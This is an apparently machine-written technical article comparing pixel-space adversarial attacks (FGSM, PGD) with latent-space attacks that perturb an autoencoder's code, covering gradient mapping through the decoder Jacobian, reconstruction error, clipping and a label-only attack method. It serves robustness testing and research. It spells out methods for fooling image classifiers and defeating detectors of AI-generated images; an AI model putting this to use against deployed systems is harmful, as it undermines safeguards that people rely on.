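# Adversarial perturbations made from latent-space gradients, compared with pixel-space attacks

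## Adversarial examples, gradients and latent spaces

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list for each picture. The classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, although the two look the same to a person. Robustness testers search for such inputs to find out how easily a classifier fails. Most of their methods adjust the pixels directly. A newer group of methods adjusts a compressed description of the picture, which is a much shorter list of numbers, and uses a neural network to turn the altered description back into pixels. This takes more computation, so it is worthwhile only if the changes are harder to see or mislead more models.

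People were evading machine-learning systems well before deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes how spammers added characters to their messages to get past filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers fail under changes too small to see. They also found that the same altered image often misleads several networks with different designs or training data, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes.

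### The loss and its gradient

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, so it is one point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. This space is the classifier's input space, usually called pixel space when the inputs are images.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that is small when a model with parameters θ assigns a high probability to the correct label y of a sample x. Cross-entropy, a common choice, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Developers train a model by adjusting θ to lower the loss on fixed samples, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. To choose those changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

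### Norms and the perturbation budget

To measure "slightly", let δ be the difference between the altered sample and the original. The L∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two samples, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. A perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that a test allows.

The L2 and L∞ norms do not convert into each other. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of 1.73 and an L∞ norm of 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives nearly the same L2 norm, 1.74, but an L∞ norm of only 0.03. Readers of a published test therefore need to know which norm ε refers to. They also need the pixel scale, because papers write the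 same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.

A perturbation budget can also be too large to test robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, leaving a classifier no way to recover the original label.

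### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every one of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size m, the output rises by ε·m·n. The L∞ norm of the change is still ε, however large the picture, while the effect grows with the number of inputs. Many tiny changes add up to a large one. The authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

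x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε towards higher loss. A final clipping step returns any value that has left the valid range. This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. For a targeted attack the tester picks a label t and steps the other way, to lower the loss for t, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

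x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

For an L2 budget, the corresponding attack divides the gradient by its L2 norm and multiplies the result by ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2". Pixels with larger gradients in magnitude change more than the others.

In 2014, one FGSM step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%. These figures are now of historical interest, because neither model had any defence and the perturbation was large. A perturbation of that size was acceptable only because the digits are almost pure black and white.

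A single step relies on the loss being close to linear all the way across the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps of size α and computing a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π is the projection, which under an L∞ budget resets any pixel value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD examples with α = 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

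The same group also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were similar, with no high outliers. The group therefore conjectured that no attack using only input gradients will find points with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture is supported by experiments on two small-image datasets, and it explains why PGD became the usual benchmark for pixel-space attacks.

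### Three levels of access

FGSM and PGD need the input gradient, which an attacker does not always have. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient exactly by backpropagation. Other attackers can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, sometimes with confidence scores and sometimes only as a label. They have to estimate the gradient, and each estimate requires queries. An attacker with no access to the target can build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a known model that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) groups query attacks and transfer attacks under "black-box", but a defender can count and limit queries and cannot do the same for an attack prepared on another model.

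In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack was weaker when it did not use the target network's own gradients. Seven-step PGD with those gradients reduced the network's accuracy to 50.0%. When the same attack was built on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had been trained only on unperturbed images, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the network's accuracy without an attack. A transfer result therefore depends on both models, and a weak transfer attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

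Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of tested samples whose prediction the attack changes as intended. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it predict the label the attacker chose.

### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder maps a sample x to a shorter list of numbers, the latent code z = E(x), and the decoder maps a code back to input space. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. The two networks are trained so that D(E(x)) is close to x. Because the code is short, they have to keep the information most needed to reconstruct x and discard the rest.

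In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the code, and training draws the code at random from that distribution. An extra term in the loss penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. The intended result, according to *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017), is that similar codes decode to similar pictures. Attacks that move through latent space in small steps depend on this property. The decoder is also differentiable, so the loss gradient can pass back through it to the code.

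Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained a range of autoencoders for image generation. One of them shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. This reduces a 256 × 256 colour picture from 196,608 numbers to a 32 × 32 × 4 code of 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that uses this kind of autoencoder, also shrinks each side by a factor of eight, turning pictures of 512 × 512 pixels into codes of 64 × 64 positions (*Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, 2025).

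Encoding an image x and decoding it again gives D(E(x)), which differs from x by the reconstruction error. For the autoencoder with the 4,096-number code, Rombach and colleagues report an average PSNR, a logarithmic measure of mean squared pixel change, of 24.19 decibels. That corresponds to a typical error of roughly 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, twice the CIFAR-10 budget above, before any adversarial perturbation is added. A latent-space method has to deal with this error.

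### The manifold idea

An image made of random pixel values looks like static, because photographs take up a very small part of pixel space. Many researchers assume that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The success of autoencoders is some evidence for this. Rombach and colleagues observe that most bits of a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, and designed their training objective to keep reconstructions on the image manifold.

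The pictures that the decoder D can produce form a set with at most as many dimensions as the code, here 4,096 in a pixel space of 196,608 dimensions. For attacks, a picture counts as on-manifold if it lies on or close to that set. This set is slightly different from the set of natural photographs, since Kos and colleagues found that some codes far from the training data decode to implausible pictures.

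A pixel-space step can go in any direction, while a latent-space search is restricted to images the decoder can produce. Under the same fixed budget, the loss that the latent-space search reaches cannot exceed the highest loss in the whole permitted region. If the conjecture about PGD holds, there is little reason to expect a latent-space search to raise the loss further than PGD when the gradients are known and the L∞ limit is the same.

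The argument for restricting perturbations to latent space is that they should transfer better to other models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) argues that pixel-space gradients exploit fine, noise-like patterns peculiar to one architecture, whereas small steps in latent space decode to smooth changes over larger areas. It argues that these smooth changes are more likely to affect features that different architectures share, and to survive resizing and cropping. This is an empirical claim, and it can fail for a particular decoder or target.

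### What "latent attack" can mean

The literature uses "latent-space attack" for at least three different operations, whose success rates measure different things. Guo and colleagues apply the term to anything that manipulates a model's internal representations.

In one kind of attack, the attacker changes pixels to control the encoder's output. Kos and colleagues imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes. The attacker runs a chosen picture through the encoder E to get a code zₜ, then looks for an image x* that resembles an ordinary image x but has a code close to zₜ. To find it, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the distance from x to x* and the distance from E(x*) to zₜ. The sender sees an image that looks like x, but the receiver decodes one that looks like the attacker's picture. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 such images decoded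 to a convincing zero.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, apply the same operation to some detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors run a picture through a generator's autoencoder and flag it as fake if the reconstruction error is low. The attack alters the pixels, within an L∞ budget, to move the code as far as possible from its original position and make the reconstruction worse. In a test with 300 synthetic and 100 real images, the detectors generally did no better than chance once the budget reached 3/255 or 4/255, both under this attack and under a variant that raises the reconstruction error directly. Demchenko and colleagues call the first version a latent space attack, although it changes only pixels. They expect the largest shifts in the code to come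 from leaving the manifold.

*LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) describes an attack that alters a code in transit between the encoder and the decoder. The attacker uses face photographs labelled as smiling or not smiling to learn one fixed offset, which flips the label of the decoded face when added to almost any code. In one version, a classifier's confidence that a face was smiling was 0.98 for faces changed from not smiling to smiling, against 0.80 for untouched photographs of people smiling. The classifier was correct, since the decoded faces generally do smile. The attack deceives a receiver who never sees the original, so it doesn't need to limit how much the pixels change.

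The remaining operation uses the autoencoder to attack a different model. Shaar and colleagues encode a picture x, then change its code z to raise a separate classifier's loss on the decoded picture D(z), with a penalty wherever a decoded pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The encoder and decoder are not changed. Success depends on the classifier's label and the size of the change in pixels, as it does for FGSM and PGD, so this operation can be compared directly with pixel-space attacks. The following comparison covers this operation, and "latent attack" refers only to it from here on.

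## Computing the latent gradient and mapping it to the input

FGSM and PGD backpropagate the loss through the classifier and stop at the pixels. A latent attack places the decoder D in front of the classifier and continues the backward pass to the latent code z. For a picture x, the procedure is:

1. Encode the picture to get its code, z = E(x).
2. Decode the code to get a picture, D(z).
3. Run the classifier on D(z) and compute the loss for the correct label.
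4. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier and then the decoder. The result is the latent gradient h, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the code rises.
5. Move the code a small step along the latent gradient, to z + αh.
6. Decode the new code and check the label. If the label is still correct, return to step 3.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use this loop in a very simple form. With D for the decoder, their update rule is:

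z ← z + η · ∇f(D(z))

Here f is the classifier's score for a chosen class, η is the step size, and the gradient is with respect to z. The loop ends when the score reaches a preset value. The output is the decoded picture itself, which is called full decoding. On 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, using a VAE with a 64-number code, the loop turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. Goldwasser and Hooker want such visible changes because they aim to show people what would have to change in a picture for the classifier to give a different answer. Someone testing robustness also needs to limit the change, because a classifier that labels the redrawn digit as a 9 is correct.

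Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, set the limit in latent space. Their method is PGD applied to the code. It starts from a random offset Δz within a radius ε and repeats:

Δz ← Π( Δz + α · h / ‖h‖ )

Here h is the latent gradient at z + Δz, and Π is PGD's projection, applied to the offset Δz. For an L∞ limit, sign(h) replaces h / ‖h‖. The group used the decoded pictures as extra training data. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) uses a one-step sign version for text. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack changes the latent code and decodes it into new words.

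Limiting the change to the latent code does not limit how much the pixels change. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) runs both FGSM and PGD in the latent space of generative models and notes that the resulting examples have no norm bound in input space.

The extra network also takes time and memory. *LatentStealth* (2025), an attack on models that estimate human pose and body shape, starts with a perturbation in latent space but refines it in pixel space, because every latent update needs a full pass through the decoder.

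### From the input gradient to the latent gradient

The decoder Jacobian J connects the two gradients. It has one row for each pixel value and one column for each number in the code. The entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which pixel value i changes as code number j rises, so column j is the pattern of pixel changes associated with that number.

Let g be the input gradient at the decoded picture. If code number j rises by a small amount t, pixel value i changes by Jᵢⱼt, and this raises the loss by gᵢJᵢⱼt. Adding up over all pixel values and dividing by t gives the latent gradient's entry for code number j:

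hⱼ = Σᵢ Jᵢⱼgᵢ, or for all entries together, h = Jᵀg

This is the chain rule. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for model inversion attacks, which use a trained classifier to reconstruct typical pictures from its private training data. The paper points out that each entry of h measures how fast the loss rises when the picture moves along one of the decoder's patterns.

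Backpropagation computes the product Jᵀg directly, without storing J. For the autoencoder with a 4,096-number code and 196,608 pixel values, J has about 805 million entries.

To find the effect on the picture, the attacker maps the latent step αJᵀg back through the decoder. For a small step, the picture changes by J times the change in the code:

- pixel step: αg
- latent step, after decoding: αJJᵀg

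To first order, the decoder affects the direction of the attack only through the matrix JJᵀ. The comparison assumes that both attacks use the same g, but in practice a latent attack computes g at D(E(x)), which differs from x by the reconstruction error.

The latent step raises the loss by about α‖Jᵀg‖². This can't be negative, so a small enough latent step never lowers the loss. But it can be zero even when g is large, if g is perpendicular to every column of J. In that case, the classifier is sensitive only to changes that the decoder can't make from the current code.

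The attacker can also stop the backward pass partway through the decoder. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) splits the decoder into two parts and perturbs the activations passed between them. The formula stays the same, with J now describing only the later part. The split can fall anywhere from the decoder's input, which gives a latent attack, to its output, where J is the identity matrix and the attack changes the pixels of the reconstructed image directly.

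### What the decoder amplifies and removes

The singular value decomposition shows what JJᵀ does to the gradient. It splits J into separate channels, at most one for each number in the code. Each channel has a direction wᵢ in latent space, a pattern uᵢ in pixel space and a strength σᵢ, called a singular value. The directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the patterns, and all have length 1. Moving the code a small distance t along wᵢ changes the picture by σᵢt along uᵢ.

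The gradient passes through each channel twice, once on the way back to the code and once when the decoder turns the step into pixels. Each passage multiplies it by σᵢ:

JJᵀg = Σᵢ σᵢ² (uᵢ·g) uᵢ

A channel with σ = 3 multiplies its part of the gradient by 9, and one with σ = 0.5 multiplies its part by 0.25, so two parts that are equal in g differ by a factor of 36 in the decoded step. The decoded perturbation is therefore weighted towards the directions in which the decoder's output changes most, even if the classifier is no more sensitive to them. Very small singular values can also make the latent gradient vanish.

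JJᵀ removes any part of g that lies outside the span of the patterns uᵢ. The code has 4,096 numbers, so JJᵀ removes at least 192,512 of the 196,608 dimensions of pixel space. Peng and colleagues describe this as denoising and call JJᵀ an "unnormalized projector". A true projection P would remove the same dimensions but leave the rest of g unchanged, which JJᵀ does only if every σᵢ is 1.

*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a true projection. It estimates the directions along the data manifold at the starting image, makes them perpendicular and of equal length, and projects the input gradient onto them before stepping. An attacker with a decoder can get a similar result by replacing the latent step Jᵀg with (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg, provided that no singular value of J is zero. This cancels the decoder's uneven scaling of different directions, but it requires solving a linear system with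 one equation per latent dimension.

A limit on latent step size is a poor substitute for a perturbation budget, because a small latent step of L2 length r can change the picture by anything from the smallest singular value of J times r to the largest times r. The effect of a step of the same length can be invisible in one direction and obvious in another. It can also differ between pictures, because J depends on z.

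Yüksel and colleagues use a normalizing flow, which is an exception to the idea that decoding filters the gradient. A flow is exactly invertible, so decoding an unchanged code returns the original picture. Exact invertibility also requires the code to have as many dimensions as the picture. J is then square and has no zero singular values, so the flow reweights the directions in g without removing any.

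### Three ways to map a latent step

Let v be a latent step, such as αJᵀg. Descriptions of published attacks do not always make clear which of three possible methods turns v into a change in pixels. The difference can be shown with a toy decoder, D(z) = (z, z²), which turns one number into two "pixels". Let z = 1 and v = 0.1. At z = 1, the Jacobian is (1, 2).

| Mapping | Result | What it computes |
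|---|---|---|
| Jv | (0.1, 0.2) | the change along a straight line that touches the decoder's surface at D(z) |
| D(z + v) − D(z) | (0.1, 0.21) | the actual change in the decoded picture |
| D(v) | (0.1, 0.01) | the picture whose code is v |

Jv and the actual change, D(z + v) − D(z), nearly agree because the step is small. The gap is v² in this example, so it shrinks faster than the step does. It matters for larger steps, such as v = 1, where Jv is (1, 2) and the actual change is (1, 3). Most attackers use the actual change, which needs only ordinary decoding, while Jv is mainly useful for analysis.

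*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference D(z + v) − D(z) when the target returns only a label. The method encodes the photograph once and decodes many altered versions of the code. From each decoded image, it subtracts the image decoded from the original code, then adds the difference to the photograph. The classifier's labels show which alterations cause a misclassification, so the method needs neither J nor g.

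Khine and colleagues also claim that working with differences raises the number of dimensions available to the attack from k, the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Their proof lets both decoded images in the difference vary, but in an attack on one photograph, one of them is always the image decoded from that photograph's code. The available perturbations are therefore the decoder's outputs, all shifted by the same amount. A shift does not add dimensions, so the limit for one photograph is still k.

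D(v) treats a step as if it were a code. For a small v, it is approximately D(0) + J₀v, where J₀ is the Jacobian at the code 0. This differs from Jv in two ways:

- **Wrong location.** J₀ describes how the picture at code 0 would change, while the attacker wants to know how the picture at z would change. In the toy example J₀ is (1, 0) and J is (1, 2), so D(v) almost entirely misses the change in the second pixel.
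- **Added offset.** D(0) is a picture, and it stays in the result however small v becomes. The toy decoder hides this because its D(0) is (0, 0). If the decoder were (z, z² + 5), the first two mappings would give the same results as before, but D(v) would be (0.1, 5.01).

Subtracting D(0) removes the offset, but the decoder is still evaluated at the wrong location in latent space. The three mappings agree for every step only if the decoder is linear and has no constant term, as when it only enlarges a small grid of numbers to the size of the image.

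Two published attacks come close to decoding a gradient in this way, but neither passes the latent gradient itself to the decoder. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) draw random latent vectors v of length 1 and decode each one to D(v). They add a small multiple of D(v) to the current picture and query the target model for a label. D(v) gets a plus sign if the label is the one they want and a minus sign otherwise. They estimate the input gradient as the average of these signed vectors.

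Li and colleagues use the decoder to produce vectors in what they call gradient space. They treat its outputs as directions for changing a picture, so they mostly avoid the problem of choosing a code z at which to take the Jacobian. Their mathematical analysis uses a more general estimator, which first estimates the gradient in latent space and then multiplies it by the decoder's Jacobian (the Jv mapping).

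The other attack, *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), adds D(v) to the photograph but searches over v itself, so D(v) does not have to represent a step taken at another code.

Readers of a published method should check what the decoder D produces and what the attacker optimises. Describing a perturbation as D(v) is valid if the attacker searches over v, but wrong if v is a gradient computed at the latent code z and D produces ordinary images.

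### Why the pixel gradient wins at equal length

A fair comparison of the perturbations αg and αJJᵀg scales both to the same length in pixel space and measures how much each raises the loss. Comparing them at the same α is not very informative, because JJᵀ changes the length of the step as well as its direction.

Suppose that the loss is locally linear, meaning that its slope stays constant over the length of the step. A change δ to the picture then raises the loss by g·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on this:

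g·δ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖

To prove the inequality, we scale both vectors to length 1, giving a = g/‖g‖ and b = δ/‖δ‖. The squared distance between a and b is 2 − 2a·b. A squared distance can't be negative, so a·b is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when a and b are identical. Multiplying by the original lengths gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖‖δ‖.

Therefore, no direction of equal L2 length can raise a locally linear loss more than g does. A better autoencoder doesn't change this, because any change it produces is still one of the possible changes δ.

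A picture with four pixels shows how much a latent step can lose. Let g = (3, 1, 0, 2), and let the decoder have a code of two numbers with these columns:

(1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2

This decoder can only change the first two pixels together and the last two together. The latent gradient Jᵀg is (4, 2)/√2, and the decoded direction JJᵀg is (2, 2, 1, 1), which is g with each pair of entries replaced by their average.

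Doubling the first column makes the decoder respond twice as strongly to the first number in its code. The decoder can still produce the same changes, but the decoded direction becomes (8, 8, 1, 1).

| Step | Direction in pixel space | Loss gain per unit of L2 length | Share of the pixel step's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel step | (3, 1, 0, 2) | 3.74 | 100% |
| Latent step, equal columns | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 3.16 | 84.5% |
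| Latent step, first column doubled | (8, 8, 1, 1) | 2.98 | 79.7% |

With equal columns, the decoded perturbation has to be about 1.18 times as long as the pixel perturbation to raise the loss by the same amount. Doubling the first column increases this ratio to about 1.25.

The fall from 100% to 84.5% comes from changes that the decoder can't make, so no choice of latent step can recover it. The further fall to 79.7% comes from uneven singular values. A true projection recovers the second loss because it returns (2, 2, 1, 1) for either decoder.

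Taking the sign of the latent gradient also changes the result, and whether this does better than the plain latent gradient depends on the decoder. With equal columns, the sign step decodes to a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) and achieves 80.2%, which is worse than the plain latent gradient. With the first column doubled, the sign step happens to produce (2, 2, 1, 1) and achieves 84.5%.

### How large the loss could be for real classifiers

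The largest share that any decoded direction can achieve is ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖, the length of the gradient after a true projection divided by its original length. Peng and colleagues call this ratio the alignment score. In the four-pixel example, it is 0.845.

Even a random gradient partly aligns with the decoder's patterns. For a code of k numbers and a picture of n pixel values, its expected score is about √(k/n). This is 0.71 in the four-pixel example and 0.14 for the autoencoder with 4,096 numbers and 196,608 pixel values. At a score of 0.14, the best decoded perturbation would have to be about seven times as long as the pixel perturbation to produce the same first-order gain.

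Peng and colleagues measured the score during model inversion attacks on face images, using one low-resolution and one high-resolution generator. For classifiers with standard training, the scores were only slightly above those of random vectors, and they stayed low even as the classifier's confidence in the target class rose steadily. Most of the input gradient therefore lay outside the changes that the generators could make, but the small remainder was enough to change the classifier's output.

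These measurements suggest the handicap in a white-box test may be much larger than the 15% in the toy example. They don't show its size for an ordinary adversarial attack, because they come from generated faces being moved toward a target class. Other decoders or classifiers could score differently. Peng and colleagues also designed a training objective that raises the alignment, so the score depends partly on the classifier's training.

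Peng and colleagues regard the part of the gradient that the generator removes as noise, which makes sense for their purpose because it doesn't help to reconstruct a recognisable face. An attacker who wants only a wrong label has no reason to discard that part, since every part of g raises the loss of the classifier used to compute it.

### What could still favour the latent route

The equal-length result assumes a short step, an exact gradient, a single classifier and the L2 norm. A latent attack could outperform a pixel-space attack when one of these assumptions fails.

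The direction in which the loss initially rises fastest does not always raise it most over a longer step. Suppose that the loss rises by 3.74t − 2t² along the pixel gradient and by 3.16t − 0.5t² along the decoded direction, where t is the length of the step. The pixel step raises the loss more at t = 0.1 (0.35 against 0.31) but less at t = 1 (1.74 against 2.66). PGD reduces this risk by taking smaller steps than FGSM, so beating FGSM alone is weak evidence that a latent attack improves on pixel-space attacks.

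**Noisy gradient estimates.** An attacker who has to estimate the gradient from queries does not know g exactly, and a shorter list of unknowns is easier to estimate. Li and colleagues derive limits on the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For a linear decoder with perpendicular columns of length 1, and very small test perturbations, the expected similarity is proportional to:

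alignment score × √(B/k)

B is the number of sampled directions, each of which requires one query, and must not exceed k. For a pixel-space estimate, the alignment score is 1 and n replaces k.

With 100 queries and the picture and code sizes above, the pixel-space value is √(100/196,608), or 0.023. The latent value is 0.156 times the alignment score. If the score is 0.14, as it would be for a random gradient, the latent value is about 0.023 and the attacker gains nothing from the shorter code. If the score is 0.3, the latent value is 0.047, about twice the pixel-space value. A smaller latent space therefore helps only when the decoder's patterns match the classifier's gradient better than chance.

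Under an L∞ budget, the best pixel direction is sign(g), which is (1, 1, 0, 1) in the four-pixel example and raises the loss by 6 for each unit of ε. The latent sign step, which decodes to (1, 1, 1, 1), raises the loss by the same amount, and no direction can do better under that norm. If size is measured by visual similarity instead, the pixel gradient is not guaranteed to give the best direction, and a smooth decoded change may count as smaller than a noisy one of the same L2 length.

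The bound applies only to the classifier used to compute g. In a transfer attack, that classifier is a surrogate for the target. The target has its own gradient, so the best direction for the surrogate may not be the best for the target. Shaar and colleagues rely on this when they compute the latent gradient on a surrogate, using Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

The four-pixel example shows how a decoded step could transfer better than a pixel step. The surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part that the decoder can produce, (2, 2, 1, 1), and a part that it removes, (1, −1, −1, 1). Suppose the target's gradient has the same first part, but its second part has the opposite sign, giving (1, 3, 2, 0). A pixel step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by 1.60 per unit of step length, and the decoded step raises it by 3.16. If the target's gradient were instead (1, −1, −1, 1),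 the pixel step would raise the loss by 1.07 per unit of step length and the decoded step would not raise it.

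## Adding the decoded perturbation to the sample

A latent step v changes the decoded picture by d = D(z + v) − D(z). The attacker can submit D(z + v) itself to the classifier (full decoding), as Shaar and colleagues do, or add d to the original x and submit x + d (residual superposition), as Khine and colleagues do. The two methods give the same picture only if the autoencoder reconstructs x perfectly. Creswell and colleagues had already plotted d in 2017, but only to show how their latent offset changed the decoded faces.

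### What happens to the reconstruction error

Let r be the reconstruction error, so that x = D(E(x)) + r. It contains whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, such as fine texture and sharp edges. With z = E(x), the two submitted samples are:

- full decoding: D(z + v) = x + d − r
- residual superposition: x + d = D(z + v) + r

Superposition keeps r, which full decoding discards. If the latent code is left unchanged, superposition therefore returns the original photograph, while full decoding returns a reconstruction that differs from it.

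The toy decoder D(z) = (z, z²) shows the effect. For the sample x = (1, 1.5), an encoder that returns the first coordinate gives z = 1, so the reconstruction is (1, 1) and r is (0, 0.5). A latent step of 0.1 gives d = (0.1, 0.21).

| Method | Submitted sample | Change from x | L2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoding | (1.1, 1.21) | (0.1, −0.29) | 0.31 |
| Residual superposition | (1.1, 1.71) | (0.1, 0.21) | 0.23 |

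The latent step was meant to raise the second value, but full decoding lowers it because the reconstruction error is larger than the step's effect.

The squared L2 length of the change under full decoding is ‖d‖² + ‖r‖² − 2d·r. If the encoder picks the code whose decoded picture is closest to x, then r is perpendicular to the decoder's surface and d·r is close to zero for small steps. Trained encoders only approximate this. For the autoencoder with the 4,096-number code, r has a typical size of 16 levels on the 0–255 scale. If d has a typical size of 4 levels and is perpendicular to r, full decoding changes the picture by about 16.5 levels and superposition changes it by 4.

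Reconstruction error alone can also change the classifier's prediction. A tester who uses full decoding should therefore classify D(E(x)) before attacking it. Otherwise, some of the successes may be due to reconstruction error rather than the latent step.

The choice of method also affects where the attacker computes the gradient. Under superposition, the classifier sees x + d, so the latent gradient is J(z + v)ᵀg with g taken at x + d. At the first step d is zero, so g is the gradient at the original photograph, as in PGD. An attacker who finds v by full decoding and switches to superposition at the end has optimised the loss for a different picture, so the attack may fail once r is added back.

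Full decoding is still the right choice for testing a classifier on images the decoder can produce. The attack then naturally starts from the reconstruction, and the tester should report the adversarial image's distance from the reconstruction and from the original photograph separately.

### Clipping and the decoder's surface

Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Many decoders end in a function that keeps every output in this range, so full decoding needs no correction. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, by Vojtěch Čermák and Lukáš Adam, lists this as an advantage of attacking through a decoder. If a decoder's output has no such limit, the attacker has to clip it.

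Superposition can push pixel values outside the valid range even when both decoded pictures are within it. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.98 in the photograph, 0.90 in the reconstruction and 0.95 after the latent step. Then d is 0.05 and the sum is 1.03. Clipping reduces the sum to 1, so the pixel changes by 0.02 instead of 0.05. Clipping removes the most perturbation from very bright and very dark areas.

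Clipping never moves a pixel value further from the original, because the original value is already valid. A sample that met its perturbation budget before clipping therefore still meets it afterwards, but clipping can weaken the attack. The tester should classify the clipped image, then classify it again after saving it as an 8-bit file, which rounds every value to the nearest of 256 levels.

The superposed sample also generally lies off the decoder's surface, the set of pictures D can produce. The sum x + d equals D(z + v) + r, which is a point on the surface shifted by r, and shifting a point on a curved surface in this way generally moves it off the surface. In the toy example, every picture on the surface has a second value equal to the square of the first. The superposed sample (1.1, 1.71) misses this by 0.5, as much as the original did.

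A superposed sample is thus not strictly on the manifold, although it is never further than ‖r‖ from it. This is harmless for a small step, since the original photograph was already off the manifold. For a large step, r may no longer match the changed image. For example, if the step moves the outline of an object, the fine detail of the old outline stays where it was.

### The construction in Latent Geometric Chords

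Khine and colleagues call their method Latent Geometric Chords (LGC). A chord is a straight line between two points on a curve, and here it joins two pictures on the surface of the decoder, which the paper calls G. With x₀ for the photograph and z_s for its code, LGC turns each altered code z into the picture:

Φ(z) = clip( x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s) )

With only labels to go on, the attack follows the boundary between codes that keep the label and codes that change it:

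1. Move away from z_s in a random latent direction until the label of Φ(z) changes, then use binary search to find the boundary.
2. Draw random latent vectors around the boundary code and query the label of each resulting picture. The first round uses 30 queries and round t uses 30√t.
3. Average the vectors, with a plus sign for those that change the label and a minus sign for the rest. The average estimates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.
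4. Search for a new boundary code along a semicircle that runs from z_s to the current boundary code and bends towards the estimated direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then output Φ(z) for the last boundary code.

Every query uses Φ(z), including the residual and the clipping. The labels therefore apply to the kind of image the attack outputs, so the attack doesn't need a label to carry over to a different image at the end.

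No point on the semicircle is further from z_s than the boundary code where the search began. Khine and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the perturbation keeps shrinking, but their inequality compares distances between codes, and a shorter latent step can still change the pixels more than a longer one.

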